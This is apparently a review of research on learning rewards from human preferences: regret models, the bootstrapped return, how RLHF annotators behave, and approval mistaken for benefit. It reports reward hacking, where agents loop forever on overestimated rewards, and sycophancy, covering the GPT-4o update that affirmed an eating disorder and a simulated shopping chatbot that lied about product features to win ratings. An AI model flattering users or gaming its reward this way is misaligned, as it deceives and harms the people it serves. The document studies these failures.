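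Learning a reward from regret is harder than learning one from partial return, because regret depends on the best policy, which changes whenever the learner revises its estimate of the reward. Knox and colleagues prepared a set of policies in advance so that they didn't have to solve the whole game again after every revision. For each candidate reward, they approximated the best policy with whichever policy in the set did best under that reward.

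They then split the answers into equal parts and trained on each part separately. With about 180 answers or more, both readings always led to near-optimal driving, although the regret reading nearly always did slightly better. With fewer answers, the regret reading led to near-optimal driving more often, though the difference was not statistically significant for the smallest sets (about 18 answers). In simulations on 100 other grids, where each model learned from answers that followed it exactly, the regret model did better at every amount of data.

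In this game, treating the answers as comparisons of summed reward mostly meant that the learner needed more answers. The study covers one small game whose rewards depended on a handful of features. Its participants had just learned the rewards, so the researchers could calculate the regret of every clip, which nobody can do for most of the behaviour that annotators judge.

### Regret read as reward

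If people do compare regret, it is surprising that systems built on partial return work as well as they do. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. Under either interpretation, the same procedure fits a number to each step so that the sums over clips explain the annotators' answers. These numbers are rewards if annotators compare partial return, but they are optimal advantages if annotators compare regret, even if the designer calls them rewards.

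A learner that treats exact optimal advantages as rewards still finds the best policies, because optimal actions earn 0 and all others earn less. The best possible total from every state is 0, so the learner doesn't need to plan ahead and the discount factor makes no difference.

In a test on 100 grids, agents learned faster from advantages than from the true rewards, even when the advantages were estimated from 100,000 simulated comparisons. They learned fastest from exact advantages.

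But the comparisons don't fix the size of the numbers, only their differences. Suppose each step costs 1 and the agent walks round a square of four cells, taking two steps towards the goal and then two away. A step towards the goal has an optimal advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. Now suppose the learner's estimates are 1.5 too high everywhere:

| Step | True reward | Optimal advantage | Learner's estimate |
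|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Towards the goal | −1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Away from the goal | −1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Away from the goal | −1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Whole loop | −4 | −4 | +2 |

If the estimate for each step is 1.5 too high, the agent gains 2 on every lap. Finishing from three steps away would earn it only 4.5, so without discounting it circles forever. In this task, any overestimate above 1 per step gives every loop a positive total. More comparisons of equally long clips can't correct the error. In the pair with regrets of 4 and 0, both sums go up by 3 and the difference is still 4, so the learner's predictions are as good as before.

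If the estimates are too low, the agent has an incentive to end the task. This does no harm when the person wants it to reach a goal quickly, but an agent that should patrol a room indefinitely would try to stop.

A learner can avoid the problem by choosing actions as TAMER does, taking the one with the highest estimated advantage. Adding 1.5 to every action's estimate doesn't change which is highest.

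To see how much the mistake matters, Knox and colleagues compared this direct learner with one that treated the estimates as rewards and maximised their sum. They did 1,080 runs, covering 90 small grids with 10, 100 or 1,000 simulated comparisons, clips of one or two steps, and answers with or without errors. They predicted that the reward-maximising learner would never finish if the loop with the highest sum of estimates had a positive sum, and would always finish if that sum was negative. It should therefore do worse than the direct learner where this tendency conflicts with the best policy, and could do better where the two agree.

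The two learners performed equally well in 1,005 runs. Of the 75 runs in which they differed, 73 went as predicted. In the other two, both learners performed close to the best possible and differed only slightly.

This is good evidence that the harm from the mistake comes from loops, and some evidence that the harm is uncommon. But the grids were small and all the answers followed the regret model. Knox and colleagues also don't know what determines whether the highest-reward loop has positive or negative reward, so a designer can't tell in advance whether the learner will avoid finishing or rush to finish.

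One suggested partial remedy, which doesn't require choosing between the two readings, is to include clips that continue after the task has ended and count each step after the end as exactly 0. Suppose one clip shows the agent reaching the goal in one step and then doing nothing for a step, and another shows two correct steps elsewhere. Both have a regret of 0, so annotators should be split evenly. If the estimates are 1.5 too high, the first clip sums to 1.5 and the second to 3, and the learner predicts that 82% of annotators will choose the second. To fit the even split, it has to lower its estimates. In tests on 30 grids, including such clips brought the highest estimate in each state significantly closer to 0 but didn't remove the error.

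### What this means for chatbot training

Knox and colleagues apply the same argument to the methods used to train ChatGPT, Llama 2 and other chatbots. Annotators compare single replies, and the developer fits a score to their choices. Each complete reply counts as one step, so the clips are one step long. The developer then trains the chatbot to give the highest-scoring reply and ignores the rest of the conversation, which amounts to a discount factor of 0.

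Using a discount factor of 0 is odd if the score is a reward, because rewards should add up over a conversation and nothing in the annotators' answers supports that choice. It makes sense if the score is an optimal advantage. An annotator who compares regret has already considered where each reply will lead, so the chatbot only needs to pick the best reply each time. The code is the same under both readings, so the regret reading justifies existing practice without changing it.

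The difference would matter if developers added up the scores over a whole conversation, say to train a chatbot on long-term outcomes. By the argument about loops, scores that were slightly too high would reward the chatbot for prolonging the conversation, and scores that were too low would reward it for cutting it short. Knox and colleagues warn against concluding from their mostly reassuring results that the partial return reading is safe, particularly since RLHF was the main safeguard for language models when they wrote. They recommend learning a reward with the regret model for such uses, but note that this is still hard for complex tasks.

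The justification also depends on the annotator being right about where a reply will lead.

### When the annotator is wrong about the world

Marklund and Van Roy object to the regret reading on these grounds. In their example, a robot on a grid has to reach a treasure quickly, and each step carries a small penalty. In clip A the robot takes one step left, towards the edge of the grid. In clip B it takes two steps right. A person who thinks the left side is a dead end prefers B. Someone who believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right prefers A, because she thinks it brings the robot close to the treasure.

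Suppose the grid doesn't wrap round, but the annotator believes it does. A learner that knows it doesn't, and assumes that she knows this too, can't explain her choice of A as a mistake. It infers that she wants the robot to go to the left edge and attaches a large reward to doing so. A learner that acts directly on the estimated advantages also sends the robot to the left edge. Both learn the policy that would be best if the grid wrapped round.

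Partial return doesn't help, because in this reading the annotator has no expectations at all. Marklund and Van Roy propose a score that includes her expectations but doesn't assume they are correct. They call it the bootstrapped return:

$$\text{score}(\sigma) = r(\sigma) + V(\text{end})$$

Here $V$ is what she expects to follow from the state where the clip ends, whether or not she is right. The learner estimates $r$ and $V$ together from her choices, then keeps only $r$. It can tell them apart because reward counts wherever it occurs in a clip, while $V$ counts only at the end. If she valued the left edge for its own sake, she would also like clips in which the robot passes through it and ends up elsewhere, but passing through it adds nothing if she only thinks it is a short cut. If two clips end in the same state, $V$ cancels out and her choice depends on the rewards alone.

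Marklund and Van Roy tested this on a five-by-five grid with two simulated people. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, but one of them believed that the grid wrapped around. Although they often made different choices, the learner recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-step clips to reach an average error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Stronger expectations about the future slowed learning, and comparing clips with the same ending sped it up. The simulated people followed the bootstrapped-return model exactly, so the test shows that the method can separate goals from beliefs when that model holds, but not that real people choose this way.

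They also worked out what happens when the learner's reading differs from how people choose, given unlimited data and a learner that knows how the world works. The table shows whether the learner ends up with a reward that matches the person's goals:

| What people compare | Read as partial return | Read as regret | Read as bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
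| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

The bootstrapped return does at least as well as the others in every row. Partial return is its special case where $V$ is 0 everywhere. But like the others, the bootstrapped return fails when people compare regret and have false beliefs, because their mistakes then affect the score of every step, not just the end of the clip.

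The last row also shows why the choice of clips matters. Suppose one action earns 0 and another earns 0.5 from the same state. Annotators compare a clip in which the first action leads to a state they value at +1 with a clip in which the second leads to a state they value at −1. The scores are 1 and −0.5, so 82% of them choose the first clip. If such pairs are common enough in the data, a learner that treats the answers as comparisons of partial return assigns the first action the higher reward. With other pairs, it would do the opposite. This generalizes the result of Marklund and colleagues, mentioned earlier, in which the learner recovered values instead of rewards.

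The two proposals also disagree about clips with different starting points. In the task where each step costs 1, a person with correct beliefs would score three two-step clips like this:

| Clip | Partial return | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts 10 steps away, walks towards the goal | −2 | 0 | −10 |
| Starts 4 steps away, walks towards the goal | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| Starts 4 steps away, walks away from it | −2 | 4 | −8 |

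An annotator who compares regret is indifferent between the first two clips and likes the third least. One who compares bootstrapped return likes the first clip least because it ends furthest from the goal, although the agent in it did nothing wrong. The delivery study doesn't settle whether people judge how well the agent acted or how good a position it ended up in, because its check on the van's prospects combined the values at the start and end of each clip. Marklund and Van Roy note that adding a term for the starting state would let their model cover both cases.

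Their model assumes that the annotator can see in a clip whether her goals are being met, so it doesn't cover clips that don't show something important. It also assumes that her beliefs about how the world works stay fixed, though a clip might change them.

### Methods built on the newer readings

The researchers behind the first regret-based learners had tested them only in simple grids. Those learners relied on an approximation of regret that assumed a simple form of reward, such as a weighted sum of known features. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, got around this by learning the policy directly. They use a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent also gets a bonus for keeping its actions varied. In this setting, the best policy and the optimal advantage determine each other:

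$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. A clip's score is then the sum of the log-probabilities that the policy gives to the actions in the clip, and training makes the actions in preferred clips more probable than those in rejected ones. The learner has no reward function to sum over, so it has no reward loops to exploit.

The estimates also can't be too high everywhere. With $\alpha = 1$, adding 1.5 to the advantage of every action would multiply every probability by about 4.5, and the probabilities would no longer add up to 1.

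On simulated robot-arm tasks learned from camera images, the method matched earlier methods that used reinforcement learning. It trained 1.6 times as fast with a quarter of the parameters, and did better on five of six tasks when it had denser comparisons. With limited data, many policies fit the comparisons equally well, including some that favour actions no clip contains, so in practice the method needs an extra term to discourage such policies. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) is among the later papers that build on it.

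Contrastive preference learning inherits the problem of false beliefs, since it learns the policy that the annotator thinks is best. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) criticises it for treating every clip as if the best policy had produced it. Suppose a skilled player and a clumsy one make the same opening move, and only the skilled one goes on to win. A learner that assumes both played perfectly has to attribute the difference to luck. The paper proposes recording which policy produced each clip and measuring regret as the gap between the best possible return and that policy's expected return.

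Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply this version of regret to chatbots that reason in steps. They argue that people judge an unfinished argument by imagining how it will continue, so the same half-finished proof can look good to an optimist and bad to a pessimist. They see a similar problem in automatic labels. Developers often label a reasoning step by how frequently continuations from it reach the right answer, then use the label as the step's reward. But the label depends on what comes after the step, so it is closer to a value than a reward.

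Kim and colleagues report consistent gains on mathematical reasoning and on datasets of human preferences, but these gains don't show that annotators compare regret. Their evidence for that is older psychological research on how people imagine outcomes and alternatives. The 1,080 runs also showed that learners with different readings often perform equally well, so good performance is weak evidence for any particular reading.

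Assmus and colleagues reject regret as the basis for comparison because annotators may not know the best policy. Their feedback model adds up the rewards in the clip, then adds an estimate of how well the policy the annotator is watching will do from the clip's last step onwards. This is close to the bootstrapped return, but with the annotator's expectations based on the agent she is watching.

SP3O asks several annotators about each pair and uses the share who prefer a clip to estimate how much better it is. If 80% prefer the first clip, the logistic rule estimates that its total reward is about 1.4 higher. The learner then makes the actions in the better clips more probable, in proportion to this gap, without fitting a reward function. In simulated robot control and language-model training, SP3O did better than three other methods in most settings, and its lead was larger on longer tasks.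 It did worse when the clips were too short or too long.

Unlike Marklund and Van Roy's learner, SP3O doesn't estimate the annotators' expectations separately. Its theory allows for errors in those expectations up to a fixed size, but any error carries over directly into the estimated gap. If most annotators believed that the grid wrapped around, SP3O would train the robot to go left.

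## Annotators who answer a different question from the one asked

Partial return, regret and bootstrapped return are competing accounts of how an annotator evaluates a clip of behaviour. All three assume that she has a goal and judges the clip by how well it serves that goal. People who compare a chatbot's replies may not do this. Some have no view about either reply, and others judge length or tone when asked about helpfulness, but their labels look the same as those of annotators who answered the question.

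### One label from the screen to the reward model

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how its labels were made. The dataset, from NVIDIA, contains over 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies and involved more than 6,400 annotators. Each annotator read a conversation and two replies to its last message, then chose one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" (−3) to "Response 2 is much better" (+3), or declared that neither reply was valid. There was no option for a tie. Annotators also explained their choices in a sentence or two.

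The meaning of "better" depends first on the instructions. Some researchers asked annotators of computer code to check whether it had enough comments and followed established coding styles, so those labels partly reflect tidiness. When the instructions don't define a word, annotators interpret it themselves. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Suppose a user writes that she has failed an exam, and one reply comforts her while the other offers a study plan. Two annotators could agree about what each reply does and still choose differently. A reward model that treats their answers as a split vote learns that the replies are about equally helpful, although neither annotator believes this.

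The label changes again when Wang and colleagues combine the answers of the three to five people who judge each pair. If five people answer −3, −1, 1, 1 and 2, the researchers keep the three closest answers (1, 1 and 2), average them to 1.33 and round to 1. They then train the reward model to rate the second reply as slightly better, although two of the five annotators preferred the first, one of them strongly. If even the three closest answers lie more than 2 apart, the researchers drop the pair because they consider it too subjective or think annotators missed something important. They also exclude pairs whose average rounds to 0 from reward model training.

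After this filtering, the annotators agree very well, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement). Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the filtering and partly to strict recruitment and quality control. The figure therefore measures agreement on the labels they kept, and is weak evidence of how much people agree on what is better.

The strength of a preference may depend on who organised the work. One company's annotators labelled three parts of the dataset, and their typical answer was "better". Another company's annotators labelled the fourth part, and their answers clustered near a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators to give firmer judgements, though the questions in the fourth part may also have been easier.

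### What annotators read before they choose

De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded how people read while they decided which of two replies was more helpful. They blurred the text so that participants had to move the mouse over words to read them. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs from a well-known dataset of chatbot comparisons.

Annotators often decided before they had finished reading. They skipped few words at the start of a reply and many more towards the end, especially in the reply they went on to reject. Overall they paused on about 55% of the words in the replies, though readers don't normally pause on every "a" and "the". Participants had to reveal the text with a mouse, which was slow and drew some complaints, so people may skip less on an ordinary screen.

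Stopping partway through a reply could explain two errors that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists as common in preference data, which are mistaking length for helpfulness and preferring fluent answers that are wrong. Someone who stops halfway can see how long the reply is and how confidently it begins, but misses a mistake in the last paragraph. De Langis and colleagues did not test this explanation. They found that annotators who agreed with each other had read about as much as those who disagreed, which suggests that skipping doesn't always hurt, though some annotators might have agreed because they skipped the same ending.

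Sometimes an annotator reads closely and still gives a puzzling label. One user asked for interesting flavourings for beef patties. One reply suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, and the other digressed to the use of mayonnaise as a weapon. An annotator lingered on the weapon remark, then chose that reply as more helpful. She may have been amused, or she may have judged which reply was more interesting instead of which was more helpful, but we can't tell from the label.

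Agreement among the three annotators was low (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They matched the dataset's original label 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that much of this disagreement isn't a clash of preferences at all. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Later work found that people answer without having an opinion in order to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The researchers sort annotators' responses into four kinds, with examples from a dataset called PRISM, in which people scored chatbot replies:

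| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Scores one annotator gave the same reply | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No view, only the need to answer | 10, 50 and 100 for "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | Leave out or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot from whatever stands out | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Improve the question, interpret with caution |
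| Measurement artifact | A failure of the task, such as careless reading or a misunderstood scale | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's message | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps not yet settled | 63 and 85 for a reply that agreed with a political statement | Train on it and allow for differences between people |

To tell the kinds apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose four consistency tests. Repeating an item later should expose non-attitudes, and rewording it should expose constructed preferences. Swapping the order of two replies should expose people who pick whatever comes first. Comparing answers to related items shows whether an annotator has a coherent position. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" would pass all four tests, because she answers the wrong question consistently. To detect her misreading,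 researchers would have to interview annotators or compare how groups respond to the same items.

Most datasets don't contain repeated items, so Ghafouri and colleagues used near-repeats from two datasets that have them. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and the two scores differed by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale in 20% of the pairs. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were, the figure was 36%. But the PluriHarms figure overstates inconsistency. It covers seven pairs of requests, and in four of them the researchers' own analysis found that one request was more harmful than the other, so annotators should have scored them differently.

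The three equivalent pairs are better evidence. Annotators' scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and nearly the same request, worded in different technical terms, at 0.

### Whether inconsistency shows that there was no preference

Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 cases in PRISM where one person's scores for the same reply to the same message differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as genuine. Non-attitudes were therefore 57% of these contradictions but a much smaller share of all ratings.

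The classification depends mainly on how the coders judged the content. One of their criteria was whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it, and they decided that nobody could about a greeting. They classified all 18 contradictions about greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes. The scores alone would not have separated the groups, since the average gap was 36.5 points for non-attitudes and 33.1 for constructed preferences.

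A person who scored "Hi there!" at 10, 50 and 100 may have been comparing it each time with other replies she had just seen, or with what she had come to expect of the chatbot. People in the dog study did something similar when they praised or punished the same step depending on what the dog had done before. The scores would then be real judgements of how the greeting compared, rather than of the greeting itself.

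Consistent ratings don't prove that an annotator has a view either. Someone who doesn't care and always leaves the slider at 50 passes every consistency test, and someone who picks scores at random will land within 15 points of their previous score 28% of the time. Suppose people with a view contradict themselves by 15 points or more on 20% of repeats, and people who answer at random do so on 72%. If half of all ratings have no view behind them, a contradicted rating has a 78% chance of being one of them. If only a tenth do, the chance is 29%. So how strongly a contradiction suggests that a rating had no view behind it depends on how common non-attitudes are, which is what the researchers were trying to find out.

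Variable answers can also come from a weak preference. An annotator who picks reply A over reply B three times in four clearly leans toward A, yet two of her answers will contradict each other 37.5% of the time. The logistic rule was designed for such cases. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this argument for constructed preferences and agree that training on them can be defensible. But they object that the rule can't distinguish a weak preference from no preference at all, or from answers that follow the wording or order of the options.

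Annotators who choose at random do much less damage to a learner trained on comparisons than annotators who consistently judge by something else, such as length. Suppose most annotators pick the better of two replies 75% of the time. If the other 40% choose at random, the better reply still wins 65% of the time. The learner underestimates the gap but gets its direction right, and more labels help. If instead that 40% always pick the longer reply, a better but shorter one wins only 45% of the time, and more labels make the learner more confident in the wrong ranking. Random answers distort ratings more than comparisons, because they pull the average towards the middle of the scale. A request that deserves 90 out of 100 for harm would average 74 if 40% of raters chose a number at random.

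In PluriHarms, less consistent annotators tended to rate requests as less harmful. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the other half, and the correlation between an annotator's inconsistency and her average harm rating was −0.65. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests.

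The paper's introduction also describes the 13.2 points as the shift in the average that filtering causes, but the analysis gives it as the gap between the two halves. Dropping the less consistent half entirely would raise the overall average by only half that gap, about 6.6 points.

The direction may come partly from the scale. An annotator who gives nearly every request 100 has a high average and little room to be inconsistent, while one who uses the middle of the scale can vary in both directions. The 18.6% also needs a baseline, since removing annotators at random would flip some close verdicts too. The more consistent annotators aren't necessarily right. If the others are more permissive because they really see less harm, filtering removes their view as well as noise.

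Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the difference in annotators' consistency, so a developer can't use them to screen for good annotators in advance. They also report that contradictions persisted among people who passed attention checks. They leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model, and don't suggest abandoning RLHF. Instead, they propose repeating a small subset of items in every dataset, which would cost little and supply the missing figure for how common contradictions are.

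### Working back from labels to criteria

A developer who can't ask annotators what they meant can look for criteria that would explain their labels. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) notes that preference data records choices without the reasons behind them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) treats finding the reasons as a compression problem, where the goal is to represent thousands of labels with a short list of written principles. The name refers to constitutional AI, in which developers write the principles first and use them to train a model.

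The inverse method has a language model propose principles that would justify the choices in a sample of pairs, such as "prefer the more concise reply". A language model then applies the list of principles to the pairs, and the list's score is the share of the original labels that the model reproduces. The researchers tested this on artificial labels made from known principles and on human labels, including those in PRISM, and used it to detect biases in the human data. A variant by Movva and others uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, instead of having a language model propose principles.

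A principle can reproduce most of the labels even if annotators didn't use it. Suppose annotators pick the more accurate reply 90% of the time and don't care about length, but the more accurate reply is also the longer one in 80% of pairs. "Prefer the longer reply" then reproduces 74% of the labels (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). Only the pairs in which the longer reply is less accurate show that this principle is wrong, because annotators pick the longer reply in just 10% of them. A developer who wants to know whether annotators reward length therefore has to find or write such pairs.

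One advantage of written principles over a reward model is that a person can read them and remove individual ones. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) suggests that filtering the list might keep a system from learning an unwanted preference for longer replies. The paper's method improved on the original method in every setting tested, by varying amounts, but pairs of replies that differ only subtly remained hard to explain. Giving the extracted principles to a language model as instructions didn't clearly improve its ability to follow users' requests.

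### People who answer as teachers

An annotator may also change her criterion because she knows what her answer is for. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Participants responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6, half from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told 110 of them that their choices would train an AI that they would meet in a later session, and a webcam icon on the screen reminded them of this. The other 103 heard nothing about training.

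The people training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less, p = 0.01) and accepted fair offers about as often as the other participants. They gave up a little real money by doing so, because their bonus was 5% of the result of one randomly chosen round. In a second experiment, people behaved the same way even when they would never meet the AI they were training, so they weren't just hoping for better offers later.

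*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the same result in five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People who had trained an AI kept rejecting more offers when they later played without training one. Developers therefore can't assume that people return to their ordinary choices after the training task.

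In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI that would respond to proposals, including some of their own. Accepting unfair offers would have earned them money immediately and taught the AI to accept their own low offers later. They still rejected unfair offers, and the researchers take this as a sign that they relied on intuition about fairness rather than calculation.

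A learner that took these rejections as ordinary choices would overestimate how much the person dislikes a small payment, because her answer was about how an AI should behave. That answer could be more useful to a developer, and it fits the finding of Ho and colleagues that people use reward and punishment to communicate. RLHF annotators also usually know that they are training a model, so when asked "which do you prefer?", they may choose the reply they think a chatbot should give. The experiments used a game about money in which fairness is the obvious issue, so they don't show how often this happens with chatbot replies.

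### Changing the annotator instead of the feedback model

If people don't answer in the way the learner assumes, a designer can change the assumption or try to change the answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tries the second approach, with the aim of leaving people's goals alone and changing only how they turn them into choices. Its participants learned the delivery game, with its van, coins and sheep, and then compared clips. The researchers tried to move some of them towards partial return (the reward collected within the clip) and others towards regret (how far the driving fell short of the best possible). They tried three methods:

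- **Showing the number.** The screen displayed each clip's partial return or regret, with no instruction to use it. Between 39 and 43 people took part in each group.
- **Training.** Ten people per group learned to calculate one of the two numbers, practised with feedback and then judged 50 pairs without seeing the number. In a further test, new groups had the same training and then judged clips from a different game, in which a spaceship flies to Earth.
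- **Rewording the question.** Nine people per group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", "Which path reflects better decision-making?" or the neutral "Which path do you prefer?".

| Method | Answers closer to partial return | Answers closer to regret | Effect on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | Yes | Yes | Better for both |
| Training, same game | Yes | Yes | Better for regret, poor for partial return |
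| Training, new game | Yes | No | Better for both |
| Rewording the question | Slightly | Not significantly | Better for both |

Showing annotators the number proves that their answers can be changed, but a designer who could calculate it would already know the reward and wouldn't need annotators. Training annotators and rewording the question are usable in practice.

Training in regret did not carry over to the new game. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people, and participants in that group reported more trouble concentrating and following the method. There was also less to gain from training, because untrained people already answered more in line with regret than the trained partial-return group did with partial return. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition, since they seem to do it naturally.

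Rewording the question was the easiest method and the least predictable. In a version of the game with tunnels that send the van to a random place, a good decision can lead to a bad result, and vice versa. In this version, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider where the van ended up, but it moved their answers significantly towards regret. The question meant to elicit answers based on regret had no significant effect.

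The groups are small, and the significance tests compare individual answers, so one or two unusual people could strongly influence the results. The researchers judged the effect on the learned reward by eye from graphs, without a statistical test.

Trained people followed the partial return model closely, yet the reward that the learner fitted to their answers led to worse driving than the reward fitted to untrained people's answers. The researchers thought this happened because, as was already known, comparisons based on partial return can't always reveal the best policy. Getting people to answer the question the learner assumes doesn't help if that question leaves out what the learner needs to know.

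For this reason, the researchers suggest deliberately asking more than one question and storing the answers separately. Partial return shows which outcomes people like, and regret shows which decisions they think were good. With chatbots, the equivalent would be to ask separately which reply is more accurate and which is kinder. The learner would then not have to infer which one an annotator meant by "helpful", but the developer would have to decide how much each counts.

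## Approval of a chatbot's reply treated as benefit to the user

Asking annotators separately about accuracy helps only if they can judge it. People often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, and they rate the reply before they have acted on it. A thumbs-up therefore reflects how the reply looked when the user read it. If a learner treats it as evidence that the reply helped the user, it can learn to give replies that look good but turn out badly.

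### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon noticed that it agreed with them about nearly everything, a habit known as sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder, asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and received them.

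OpenAI explained GPT‑4o's sycophancy in two posts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It mentioned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the signals it uses to teach its models to follow its written principles.

The second post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the weight of each affects how the model behaves. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes to how the model used feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable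 replies and had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI named the ratings as one probable contributor among several. It published neither the weights nor a test that removed one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can say how much the ratings contributed. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* pointed to another possible cause, a change in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation). The DeepLearning.AI article attributed the problem to lapses in quality control.

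OpenAI's tests before launch missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of the ones used to decide a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. A small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched it based on their reaction. But such A/B tests rely partly on thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, so, like the new training signal, they would favor a model that had learned to please people as they read its replies.

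OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to block a launch over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

### A forecast based on the reply itself

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call what a user reports in such a rating her foresight value, meaning the benefit she expects given what she believes after the conversation. The chatbot's reply can influence those beliefs, so it can change the benefit she expects without changing the outcome.

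Suppose a user asks whether she needs a visa for a trip, and the chatbot has good reason to think there is a 70% chance that she doesn't. The chatbot can say confidently that she needs no visa, or it can say that she probably doesn't need one and should check with the embassy. Checking always settles the matter in time. The trip is worth 10 to her, being turned away at the airport is worth −40, and checking is worth −2.

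The confident reply is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5 on average, and the careful one is worth 8. But the confident reply leaves her 98% sure that she needs no visa, so she expects it to be worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 40 = 9. She therefore rates it above the careful reply, which is reasonable given what she now believes.

Now suppose the chatbot starts by giving each reply half the time, and each round of training multiplies the odds of the confident reply by $e$, about 2.7, because its rating is one point higher:

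| Rounds of training | Share of confident replies | Average rating | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 8.50 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 73% | 8.73 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 95% | 8.95 | −4.4 |

The ratings go up while the user's trips get worse. If she had misjudged the trip for reasons unrelated to the reply, such as being in a good mood, her mistakes would have affected both replies alike and largely cancelled out. Here the confident wording causes the mistake, and training makes that wording more common. The annotator in Marklund and Van Roy's grid example also had false beliefs, but she already held them before giving feedback.

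### Judging after the outcome

As a remedy, Liang and colleagues propose asking for the judgement later, a method they call hindsight simulation. After the conversation, a simulated user acts on the advice, and a language model simulates what happens next. The evaluator compares two conversations only after this. The simulation may be inaccurate, but its prompt can leave out the conversation, so the chatbot earns no extra reward for making the advice sound better than it is.

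Researchers tested this with chatbots that advise on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping test, only the chatbot could see a table with the price and eight features of each of three products. The customer had a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television, and could buy one product or none. The researchers scored the result as 0 if she bought nothing and −1 if the product failed her requirement. If it met the requirement, the score was the price of the cheapest product that met it, divided by the price she paid.

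A large language model played both the customer and the evaluator, and supplied 10,000 training comparisons for each task. The table shows the results of training Llama-2-7B, a small open model, with PPO, an online method. Ratings and benefit both range from −1 to 1.

| Judgement collected | Average rating | Average true benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
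| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own, weaker model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A score of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that lacked what they needed, and nearly all of them were delighted with the advice. In one example, no television in the shop had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while the one trained with hindsight said none did.

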